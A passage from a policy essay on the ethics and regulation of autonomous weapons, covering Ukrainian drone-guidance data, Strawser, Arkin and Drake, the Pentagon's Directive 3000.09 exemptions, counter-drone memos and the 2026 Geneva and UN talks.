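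These figures are consistent with anything from almost no benefit to an eightfold improvement. CSIS's summary puts the improvement at three to four times, but its own ranges imply 3.5 to 8 times. If Jajcay's 43% is the right starting point and half of combat strikes with the TFL-1 succeed, guidance raises the success rate by only seven percentage points. Twenty strikes is also a small sample, and ten hits in twenty attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 27% and 73%.

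The government's test was easy to pass. A module that hits half the time has an even chance of hitting at least twice in three attempts, and six passes out of seven is about what one would expect if every module hit 75% of the time. The ministry adds that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the beginning of the year. This shows that soldiers are using the technology much more, but the hit rate cannot be calculated without the number of launches.

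The Australian Army Research Centre warns that soldiers in Ukraine generalise from real but partial experience. Units with guidance modules may also have better pilots or easier targets. A fair test of the modules would fit them to a random half of one unit's drones and count every launch. Even that test would not show that drones are the best weapon for the job. RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'* argues that over-reliance on drones is causing Ukraine's forces significant problems.

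The results for interceptors are even harder to interpret. *Міноборони протестувало нове покоління FPV-дронів* (LB.ua, 2026) reports that by late April the army had received twice as many interceptor drones as in the whole of 2025. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, whose ministry promotes autonomous interceptors, said that the solutions it was expanding had proved effective in combat (Defence Industry Europe). *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) gives that rate for Russia's faster jet-powered drones, but does not separate interceptors that steer themselves from Ukraine's other defences. Russia also adapts. President Zelenskyy, who has every reason to stress the threat, said that Russia planned to spend heavily on jet drones and loitering munitions for 2027.

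In nearly all of these systems, a person chose the target and the software only steered. The rates are therefore evidence about automatic steering and have almost no bearing on automatic target selection.

### Sparing one's own soldiers

In *Moral Predators* (2010), the philosopher Bradley Strawser argues that commanders pursuing a just goal have a duty not to expose their soldiers to potentially lethal danger unless the danger helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means could not. His model case is bomb disposal, where he considers it wrong to send a person if a robot can defuse the bomb just as well.

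The duty to spare soldiers unnecessary risk applies in both attack and defence. CSIS reports that Ukrainian officers call taking soldiers out of direct combat an existential necessity because Russia has far more people. But Strawser argued for this duty to justify remotely piloted aircraft, whose pilots are already far from the fighting, and software that selects targets makes those pilots only slightly safer. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi without infantry, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones, all of them controlled remotely by people.

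The duty is somewhat stronger for drone crews near the front, because the enemy hunts them. An autonomous drone could let them launch it and leave. But Strawser's principle applies only if other things are equal and the safer means does not violate the demands of justice. It does not permit a commander to protect a drone crew by putting farmers in greater danger. Walzer goes further, holding that soldiers must accept some risk to themselves to reduce the risk to civilians.

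### Accuracy, fear and revenge

Accurate weapons can protect civilians in both attack and defence. An FPV drone with a two-kilogram payload that hits a truck endangers fewer bystanders than a salvo of artillery shells. But this benefit depends on choosing the right target as well as steering precisely, and precision is limited. According to CSIS, a guided drone usually hits within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably strike a tank but not necessarily its weak spot.

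Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argues in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines might eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do when choosing targets. They feel no anger or fear, and they need not shoot first to protect themselves, so they could wait until a suspicious person opened fire. Arkin also thinks a machine could avoid the error of the *Vincennes* crew, who interpreted what they saw as the attack they expected. He proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would check each planned shot against the rules and block any that broke them.

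His evidence about soldiers came from a 2006 US Army survey of American troops in Iraq. Nearly 10% said they had mistreated civilians, for example by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were almost twice as likely to have done so. This is good evidence that anger leads to abuse, but not that machines would do better overall, because a machine without anger can still mistake a pipe for a mortar barrel.

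Restraint also doesn't always require autonomy. A remote pilot risks losing only a drone, so he has no more need to shoot first than a robot does. The benefit is largest for machines that do a soldier's work among civilians, such as guarding a checkpoint or searching a house. It is small for an attack drone with twenty minutes of battery that destroys itself when it strikes. But a remote pilot can want revenge as much as an infantryman can. An autonomous weapon would not seek revenge itself, but a vengeful commander could send it into a village with a broad target profile, and no soldier would be there to refuse. Arkin himself has supported a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons until researchers can show that the weapons meet his standard.

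### Three ways of weighing

The requirements of controllability, reliability and human oversight can be absolute limits, factors to weigh against lives saved, or thresholds that a weapon must reach before its benefits count. To see why the choice matters, suppose a brigade and a nearby town are under mortar fire from a farming district where jamming cuts every radio link. Staff officers estimate the deaths over the next month under five plans. The numbers are invented and exclude deaths among the mortar crews, who are lawful targets.

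| Plan | Own soldiers | Townspeople | Farmers killed by mistake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 8 | 20 | 0 | 28 |
| Send foot patrols | 12 | 6 | 3 | 21 |
| Use cable-guided drones, with pilots watching | 3 | 12 | 1 | 16 |
| Use searching drones, but only over evacuated fields | 1 | 10 | 2 | 13 |
| Use searching drones everywhere | 1 | 4 | 6 | 11 |

If the requirements are absolute limits, they rule out both plans with searching drones, because nobody can watch or stop the drones once the link is lost. The brigade then uses cable-guided drones, and five more people die than under the plan that kills the most farmers. Defenders of absolute limits can reply that the brigade would be killing the farmers, whereas the enemy kills the townspeople. They can also say that an army that makes one exception will make others. Their position is hardest to accept when the danger is close and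 the alternatives are poor, as when crewed aircraft attack a ship and only an automatic gun can respond in time. The conflict mostly disappears if only missiles are attacking.

If the requirements are simply weighed against the benefits, the brigade sends searching drones everywhere, because that plan has the fewest deaths. But the choice depends on how much worse it is to kill a farmer by mistake than to lose someone else to the mortars. If it is more than one and a half times as bad, the evacuated fields are the better plan, and if it is more than four times as bad, the cable-guided drones are. No formula can set this weight, and accountability is even harder to include in the table, because nobody knows how many deaths an explanation to a grieving family is worth. The staff also have to trust their estimates, which in a real army would be based partly on the drone sellers' figures.

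If the brigade uses thresholds, it first rules out any plan that fails a minimum standard. It might use Simpson and Müller's condition that a weapon must put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would. Foot patrols would kill three farmers, so a drone plan must be expected to kill fewer. Using searching drones everywhere fails this test, but using them only over evacuated fields passes. The brigade might also require a named officer to certify the evacuation and answer for it. Of the drone plans that pass, the one with evacuated fields would result in the fewest deaths.

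Under thresholds, a weapon must meet every basic requirement however great its military value, and its benefits still matter once it has. Thresholds can also be higher for a searching drone than for a counter-drone weapon, which can already be approved faster under some military rules. But somebody has to set them, and an army that is losing will want to lower them. They offer little protection unless people set them before the emergency and someone outside the unit can check them. When a plan passes narrowly, the result also depends heavily on the estimates. For example, if the evacuation leaves some families behind, an estimate of two mistaken deaths could easily become four.

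### Drake's scheme

Drake, in *Evaluating Autonomous Weapons Systems*, proposes weighing military value directly against accountability. She adapts the rule of proportionality, applying it to the use of a weapon system in general instead of to a single attack. She argues that responsibility for a weapon's errors becomes harder to assign as the weapon becomes more autonomous, and that at some point the loss of accountability outweighs the military benefit. If nobody can say where that point lies, she argues, states must stop developing and using the weapons until somebody can.

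Drake starts from a trade-off but arrives close to an absolute limit. She concludes that armies must withdraw even today's semi-autonomous weapons unless engineers redesign them or the law changes. She makes no exception for defensive use, and her reasoning covers the Patriot.

Drake's scheme correctly treats accountability as important apart from the error rate, because a weapon that errs less often can still leave nobody to answer for its errors. But she sometimes weighs the possibility of assigning responsibility against military advantage, and sometimes against the chance that the machine malfunctions or works as intended. These are different quantities, since a reliable weapon may have little military value. Her default rule is also stricter than the law she models it on. Lawyers cannot say exactly where civilian harm becomes excessive either, but the law does not forbid all attacks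 until they can.

One of Drake's main examples suggests that autonomy is only part of the problem. In October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for 29 minutes and killed 42 people. The plane had left early without its list of protected buildings, and its video feed failed. The coordinates led it to an empty field, so the crew searched by eye for a similar building. Officers who had the list did not check it before approving the new coordinates. The military disciplined sixteen people but prosecuted no one. Drake calls the gunship semi-autonomous, but people chose the hospital as the target and confirmed it. Withdrawing autonomous weapons would not have brought anyone to trial for this attack.

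### Whether cheap and safe attacks make war more likely

All the plans in the farming district assume that the war has already begun, but autonomous weapons could also make wars more frequent. If they do, the additional wars could kill more people than the weapons save in any single battle. In *Swords and Shields*, Kallenborn worries that leaders may see less risk in a war, and start one more readily, when machines take people off the battlefield. He thinks the danger is greater for an army made up largely of such machines than for one that uses a few in support. The danger comes from offensive use, since a government that wants to start a war needs weapons that can move into enemy territory.

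Kallenborn also argues that cheap autonomy may favour defenders. A defensive weapon does not have to travel and can be built for a known battlefield, so it is likely to cost less than an offensive one. A defending state could then deploy more of them and make an invasion more expensive. The unreliability of autonomous weapons may also help defenders, because they control the surroundings and can more easily create conditions that confuse the attacker's machines.

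The war in Ukraine gives some support to both views. Cheap drones have helped a smaller army resist a larger one, but Russia has also used the cheap Shahed to attack cities far from the front. The Hornet does not stay on a known battlefield either. As Kallenborn notes, a defensive weapon can support an offensive war by protecting the invading forces. Nobody has measured whether autonomous weapons make governments more willing to fight, and a single war that began for other reasons cannot settle the question.

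The objection is stronger against a government considering an attack than against one resisting an invasion. It also conflicts with Strawser's duty, because the state would be using the danger to its soldiers to make its leaders hesitate to go to war. It would be better to hold leaders accountable for the decision in another way, such as by requiring a legislative vote.

Speed can also make war more likely. Drake recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 saw a satellite warning of incoming American missiles and correctly dismissed it as an error, though he put the odds at about even. An automatic response would have been faster, but it might have started a nuclear war. The value of a fast response therefore depends on the consequences of a false alarm, which are minor if, for example, a ship's gun fires at a false echo over an empty sea and wastes ammunition.

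### What the Pentagon has chosen

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of fielding AI that does not behave quite as intended. This treats the requirements as drawbacks and gives them little weight. That judgement may be reasonable for software that sorts supply orders, where people can correct mistakes, but it needs a separate justification for weapons that attack people, because a wrongful death is irreversible.

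On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that schedules the command to begin initial operations on October 1, 2027. A new combatant command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing authority if Congress does not act. The command's approved mission is to build cheap unmanned forces quickly and in large numbers, "while winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost more than the weapons used against them. The mission statement does not include oversight or accountability. Other Pentagon rules still apply, but a commander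 judged on cost and speed will have a strong incentive to see extra testing as delay.

### What the public accepts

Campaigners against autonomous weapons sometimes appeal to public opinion, because the Martens Clause, a long-standing provision in the treaties on the law of war, refers to the dictates of public conscience. Horowitz tested this appeal with two survey experiments in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). In earlier polls that didn't describe any circumstances, most American respondents had opposed such weapons. Horowitz varied the circumstances and found that Americans became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them if this would protect American forces.

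The results show that much of the opposition is conditional, but not that the public would be right to drop it. Respondents had to assume that the military benefit was real. In a real debate, people would hear about the benefit from officials and manufacturers, whose figures may be no better than those from Ukraine.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". Three were non-lethal, such as recommending evacuation routes. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and operating a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human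 intervention.

The last of these had the least support in every country, though average support fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89 out of 7. Support dropped more between software that suggests attacks and software that carries them out than between the corresponding non-lethal uses. People therefore seem to object to the combination of killing and automation more than to either one alone.

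Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether respondents thought it wrong in principle for machines to make decisions about life and death. This belief had almost no connection with support for military AI overall, but it predicted lower support for the fully autonomous system, with a standardised coefficient of −0.17. A belief that AI benefits society predicted higher support for that system much more strongly, at 0.74. Both are correlations, so they don't show that persuading people of AI's benefits would change their view of weapons. The survey left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where more people have direct experience of these weapons.

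Neither study tests graded accountability directly. Horowitz varied the need for the weapon and the protection it gave, and the results are some evidence that people are more lenient about defence. Jungherr and colleagues described their lethal system as defensive. They expect that an offensive one would have met stronger opposition on principle, but they did not ask about one.

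## How military policy and the Geneva talks separate defensive from offensive use

American policy already contains a version of graded accountability. The military can field some defensive weapons without approval from the Pentagon's most senior officials, while most other autonomous weapons need that approval twice. The Red Cross and the government experts in Geneva instead sort weapons mainly by what they attack and whether people can control them.

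### How an American weapon gets approved

The basic standard of U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023, is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. It sets out a procedure but does not specify which levels of judgment are appropriate.

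Officials first check whether the directive applies. It does not cover mines, cyber weapons, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand. They then decide whether the weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, need no senior review. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. The chair of the Geneva talks made much the same distinction.

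An autonomous weapon does not need senior review if its intended use falls under one of three exemptions, two of which concern defence. Officials must document that an exemption applies before formal development begins and again before the weapon enters service.

Every other autonomous weapon needs approval before formal development from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest officer in the American military. Before it enters service, it needs approval again from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The weapon has to go through both stages again if engineers change the algorithms so much that it falls outside the original approval, or if the army gives it substantially different missions,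 surroundings or targets.

The reviewers have to verify the following, among other things:

| Subject | Before development | Before the weapon enters service |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that they can, and that they can use the weapon lawfully |
| Limits | The weapon completes attacks within the intended time and area, or else stops or asks an operator | Operators have clear procedures for switching functions on and off |
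| Bystanders | The design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | – |
| Reliability | Plans exist for tests in realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed it, and engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour |
| Changes during use | – | Somebody monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

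These findings cover controllability, reliability and human oversight fairly well. They would probably have kept the army from using the drone that killed the farmer in the pipe error, or at least from using it the way it did. Reviewers would have had to ask whether a desert range was realistic and whether the operators' training explained the weapon's limitations, which the one-page summary did not.

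None of the findings identifies who would answer for a wrongful attack. Reviewers must confirm that any AI in the weapon is consistent with the department's ethical principles, under which personnel remain responsible for using it, but "personnel" includes the sergeant, the major and the official who approved the drone. The procedure does help investigators by leaving a record of which senior officials approved the weapon and what they had to verify.

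### Waivers, and telling Congress about them

Any of the senior officials involved can ask the deputy defense secretary to waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The U.S. Department of Defense's original 2012 directive also allowed waivers, but not for the requirement for a legal review. The 2023 version no longer states that exception.

The change may matter less than it seems to, because the armed services have a separate duty to review the legality of their weapons, in a part of the directive that the waiver does not cover. A waiver can now remove the requirement that senior officials verify, before the weapon enters service, that lawyers have completed this review.

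The defence act for the 2026 fiscal year also requires the Pentagon to report waivers. Under US Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, the defence secretary must notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of issuing one. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified but can include a classified annex. The duty also covers waivers under any directive that replaces the current one.

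This gives legislators somebody to question, but it gives them less than the 72-hour notices that Malik and colleagues proposed for cyber weapons, because it describes a weapon rather than a deployment and may arrive after a month of fighting. The duty also doesn't cover defensive weapons that are exempt from the review, since they need no waiver. However, the same act adds legal reviews to the separate reports that Congress receives on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

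### The defensive exemptions, clause by clause

The Pentagon widened the exemptions for defence between 2012 and 2023:

| Clause | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | A human supervises the weapon | An operator supervises the weapon |
| Targets | Any, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets" | Materiel only |
| Occasion | Local defence against attempted "time-critical or saturation attacks" | The same, but only for bases and crewed platforms |
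| Bases | Static defence of manned installations | Static defence of installations with personnel, including by a weapon located elsewhere |
| Crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles | Defence by a weapon on board | Defence by a weapon on board or connected by a network |
| Uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No exemption | Defence of those deployed on operations |

A third exemption, for non-lethal and non-kinetic force such as jamming, applies only to materiel targets in both versions.

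The clause on when the weapon may be used relies on the argument that the crew has too little time to decide. An attack is time-critical if it leaves the crew only seconds, and it saturates the defence if too many missiles arrive at once. Both terms describe the situation of the captain with six seconds to decide.

Replacing "humans" with "materiel" makes the rule stricter by ruling out some objects, such as buildings, that are neither people nor equipment. But in ordinary military usage, materiel includes ships, tanks and aircraft, with or without people inside. A gun that selects an attacking plane therefore qualifies under both versions, even though it will probably kill the pilot. The exemption restricts what a weapon may select as a target but still allows uses that kill people.

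Since 2023, the weapon no longer has to be on the ship or at the base it protects. A network lets a battery on one hill defend a base behind another hill, which is useful against low-flying missiles. It also weakens the argument based on the weapon's location, because the crew may know little about the sky they are firing into and have to rely on data from another unit's radar. Shared data caused problems on both the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg*.

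The largest change is the exemption for uncrewed vehicles. Suppose an uncrewed American boat with an automatic gun is patrolling off a hostile coast and fires on an approaching crewed patrol boat. Nobody on the American side is in danger, so the defence of human life cannot explain why this weapon should need less approval than others. The English statute on spring guns was lenient only about those set inside a house at night, and the new exemption is like extending that leniency to guns in the garden. The boat's gun may well be legal, since soldiers may lawfully kill enemies to protect equipment, but that does not make it a good candidate for lighter review.

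The new clause also does not require that anyone be attacking the boat. It covers autonomous weapons that engage materiel targets "for defending" an uncrewed vessel, and omits the words about time-critical and saturation attacks. Read broadly, it could cover destroying a coastal radar before the enemy used it to aim a missile. The clause still requires an operator who can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. If the enemy jams the boat's radio link, nobody can do that, and the gun should no longer count as operator-supervised unless it stops firing when the link fails.

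### Which sense of "defensive" the Pentagon uses

The directive's rules do not depend on whether the war is just or what the operation is for. A destroyer supporting an invasion can use its automatic gun on the same terms as one guarding its own harbour. The exemption for bases and crewed platforms combines the other two senses of "defensive", since the weapon must target objects and must be responding to an attack. This exemption also depends on what the weapon protects. As worded, the exemption for uncrewed vehicles does not require the weapon to be responding to an attack.

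| Weapon and use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun on automatic, firing at missiles or an attacking plane | No | Defends a crewed ship against materiel |
| Interceptors that guard a base from a launcher ten miles away | No, since 2023 | Networked defence of a base |
| Automatic gun on an uncrewed boat | No, since 2023 | Defends a deployed vessel |
| Drone that hits the truck its operator marked | No | Semi-autonomous |
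| Sentry gun that selects people approaching a base | Yes | Targets people |
| Munition that searches a valley for tanks | Yes | Does not defend a base, platform or vehicle |
| Drone that searches a district for mortar crews | Yes | Targets people, and hunts the attackers instead of intercepting their shells |

The fourth row is an offensive use that needs no senior review because a person selected the truck, so the Pentagon does not grade by offence alone. Among weapons that select their own targets, however, its policy is quite close to graded accountability. Top officials must sign off on attacks and on anything aimed at people, but not on defence against objects.

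The procedure varies the level of approval required beforehand, but it does not make anyone more liable to blame or punishment after an attack than after a defensive shot. Varying the approval makes sense, because the people who buy a ship's gun have years to consult three senior officials, while a crew under attack has no time to do so. But the crew of a defensive gun will also have less time to correct a mistake, so it matters more that somebody finds the mistake beforehand. This is a reason to ask why buying a defensive gun should need less scrutiny than buying any other.

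Past accidents make the question more pressing, because an exemption based on intended use does not help when an airliner or a friendly jet is mistaken for an incoming missile. Exempt weapons must still pass tests and a legal review, and their designers must minimise failures. But only the senior review, which these weapons skip, requires a specific finding that the design accounts for risks to non-targets.

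The directive deals better with Kleczkowska's problem of weapons that change roles. Commanders must ensure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon outside the terms of its exemption without specific senior approval. An officer who took interceptor drones from a base and sent them to hunt trucks without that approval would break this rule, and an investigator would know whom to question.

### The overdue revision

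In early June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted in Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. The deadline passed in early September. At the beginning of December there was still no public sign of a new directive, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to American policy. The wording also matters to AI companies, because the Pentagon wants to use their models for all lawful purposes, and this directive is one of the limits that would still apply if it did.

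In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) wants the Pentagon to update its definitions but not replace them. The most important one to preserve is probably the definition of a specific target group. If officials could count "enemy tanks in this valley" as a specific group, a munition that searches for tanks would be classified as semi-autonomous, and nobody would have to review it.

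The planned Autonomous Warfare Command also creates a gap for the revision to close. The current directive makes the armed services, the Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for testing and legal review, but the new command may acquire weapons too. Vincent reports that its planners have until December 31 to confer with Congress about giving it "acquisition and service-like authorities", and until January 7 to nominate its first commander. Unless the revision gives the command the same duties, it will be less clear who must answer for testing the weapons the command buys.

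### A doctrine that expects AI to initiate attacks

Another document points toward less human involvement. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures by which American forces decide what to fire at. The text is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not published it. Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes a change from systems where humans initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

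The chapter is a forecast and does not authorise any weapon. According to the same report, the doctrine also says that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires clear ethical guidelines, but it does not provide them. The doctrine's new material on reducing civilian harm appeared within weeks after an investigation into a strike in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children at a school beside a naval base. Nobody outside the Pentagon knows whether the strike influenced the text.

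In the directive, shortage of time justifies an exemption for a ship or base under attack. The targeting doctrine gives the same reason for automation in general, although much of targeting consists of planned attacks on objects that may have been in the same place for years. Some attackers are short of time too, but an army that speeds up its own attacks to outpace the enemy has chosen to have less time, so it cannot use the shortage as an excuse in the way a ship's crew can.

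A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. If the statement covers weapons as well as planning software, it is hard to reconcile with a ship's gun in automatic mode. On the day of the Bloomberg report, the Pentagon announced that it was building a network of AI agents for its commanders. Its chief AI officer promised to keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision. Even if a person approved every strike, that promise would be hard to keep because the agents would have selected much of what that person saw, as Davidovic's hostage example shows.

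### When refusing a defensive weapon needs an explanation

Drones have repeatedly flown over American military bases without permission. On September 28, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth signed a memo to get counter-drone equipment to troops faster. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the memo's message that protection "will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions".

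ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that, under the memo, commanders should weigh the operational risk of delay alongside the danger of using the equipment. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. If an official does not respond within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office. Lawyers should generally finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. If tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials will issue an interim approval while the remaining paperwork continues.

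The memo does not change the rules on when troops may use this equipment or authorise anyone to compromise public safety, according to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, which appears to be the department's own announcement.

The memo covers jammers and sensors as well as guns, and it is not specifically about autonomy. But an automatic gun that protects a base from drones would also fall under the directive's exemption for bases, so it could skip the senior review and go through a ten-day legal review.

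Counting delay as a risk is reasonable, because a drone that nobody shoots down can kill people. The target is also usually uncrewed, which is the easiest case for automation. But many American bases are close to towns and civilian air traffic, so a shot that misses or hits a misidentified light aircraft could kill civilians.

The memo also gives officials an incentive to approve weapons, because a refusal produces a signed document that goes up the chain of command. Requiring an equally specific explanation for approvals would make someone answer for mistaken approvals as well as mistaken refusals.

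Hegseth has since issued a corrected version of the memo, dated November 5. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that under this version officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The new version no longer includes a deputy general counsel who was to help coordinate a review before fielding. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of the counter-drone task force. The lawyer who forwards the reviews therefore now works for a body whose job is to get the equipment into use, though the change could be a simple correction to an organisation chart.

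### The Red Cross would grade by target

The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that target people directly and those that are unpredictable, meaning that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. A News reports that the ICRC repeated both demands after the Review Conference.

The ICRC would permit other autonomous weapons under restrictions. Its working paper for the last session of the Geneva experts (ICRC, 2026) recommends limiting their targets to "military objectives by nature". Under Additional Protocol I, an object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank or warship qualifies by nature, whereas a farmhouse that soldiers use as a command post qualifies only until they leave. Since 2021 the ICRC has also called for limits on the duration, area and scale of use, a human supervisor who can intervene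 in time, and use only where no civilians are present.

The rule about an object's nature would exclude many of the hardest cases. A white pickup is a lawful target while a mortar crew is using it, but it is a civilian vehicle by nature, so the rule would bar autonomous weapons from selecting it. The rule would also bar a drone from choosing a gas station's propane tanks, as one apparently did in Zaporizhzhia, even if an army was using them to refuel its trucks.

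None of this depends on whether the use is offensive or defensive. A sentry gun on the border between the Koreas would be illegal if it selected people as targets, even if its purpose was defensive. A munition that hunts tanks far inside enemy territory could be legal if it met the other conditions. The ship's gun easily meets the conditions when it fires at missiles over an empty sea. It can also meet them when it fires at an attacking bomber, even though the crew would die, because its target is the aircraft.

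The obvious objection to grading by target is that an attack on a bomber or a tank kills the people inside, just as an attack on a soldier on foot kills the soldier, and nobody has judged whether they in particular should die. Leveringhaus had this in mind when he treated unintended deaths as the more serious problem with these weapons.

The law of distinction gives good support to the ICRC's approach. Whether a person is a lawful target can change from one minute to the next, for instance when he is wounded or drops his rifle, and someone who looks like a fighter may turn out to be a farmer. A tank remains a military object, and a crew that wants to surrender can usually show it by climbing out. So a weapon that recognises objects has a far easier task than one that has to interpret people's behaviour. This is a reason to expect it to be more reliable, but it does not show that killing a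 tank crew without a human decision respects their dignity any more than killing an infantryman that way would.

A rule about targets is also harder for governments to abuse than a rule about defence, because an officer can describe the same drone as protecting a base or as hunting its attackers. Whether a target profile includes people is more definite, and an inspector with access to the software could check it. Verification would still be difficult, because a state could pass the inspection and add people to the profile in the next update.

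The Pentagon and the ICRC both distinguish autonomous weapons that target people from those that target objects. The Pentagon requires three officials to approve a weapon that targets people, while the ICRC wants a treaty that would ban such weapons.

### What the experts agreed in September

Since 2023 the Geneva experts had been working on "elements of an instrument", a text that could become a treaty or something weaker. The working draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), stated that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Any state could therefore reopen any passage until the last night, and several did. In The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, said that states had substantially diluted the text "in the last hours".

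Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the agreed elements affirm the need for human control and judgement to comply with international law. They also include restrictions on weapons that cannot comply. But the final version no longer refers to reliability, predictability, explainability or traceability, to the design and development of weapons, or to ethical considerations.

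The elements therefore only partly reflect the claim that machines which kill must be controllable, reliable and overseen by people. They keep a general requirement of control but lose the explicit requirement of reliability. One effect is that any duty to test is less clear. Attackers must already take feasible precautions, and they can hardly do so with a weapon whose error rate they do not know, so a lawyer could argue that they must test it. But that leaves room for dispute about how much testing is enough, and an explicit requirement would have given states a basis for a standard.

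The important words for accountability are explainability and traceability, because an explanation requires records that somebody can interpret. In 2019, states agreed in a set of guiding principles that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, since accountability cannot pass to a machine. That principle still stands, but without traceable records a state can accept responsibility in general and still be unable to explain why the farmer died.

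Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text, so either could be behind any particular cut. If Washington did object to these words, it more likely objected to other states holding it to the standards they set than to the standards themselves. The Pentagon's own ethical principles require military AI to be "reliable" and "traceable", and its directive requires data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, both governments prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and Washington wanted flexibility on human judgement in particular.

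The published descriptions of the elements do not mention an exception for defence. The characterisation depends on what a weapon can do, so it includes the ship's gun, which can kill a pilot. The restrictions depend on international humanitarian law, which counts a defensive shot as an attack under Article 49 of Additional Protocol I.

One late cut left the Geneva text with even less basis for distinguishing offence from defence. The draft referred to international law as a whole, but the final version refers only to international humanitarian law. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a resolution adopted the previous December, affirms that the UN Charter and human rights law also apply to these weapons. The Charter distinguishes aggression from self-defence, while humanitarian law treats both sides alike. States remain bound by the Charter whatever the Geneva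 text contains, but an instrument built on that text would have no basis for stricter rules on an aggressor's weapons.

### The vote in New York

Support for a treaty had been growing. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that were ready to negotiate one. By early September there were 70, a majority of the 128 members.

In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The ICRC, quoted by A News, said 163 states supported it. In December 2024 the full Assembly had adopted an earlier resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. Support has thus remained very broad, although a committee vote and a vote of the full Assembly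 are not strictly comparable.

These majorities show that most governments want rules, but the votes do not bind anyone. A state gives up little by voting for a resolution that leaves the content of the rules open. The number of supporters fell to around 100 when the question in Geneva was whether to have binding rules soon.

### The Review Conference

The convention's members met in Geneva from November 16 to 20. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. Because the convention works by consensus, any one of them could have blocked it.

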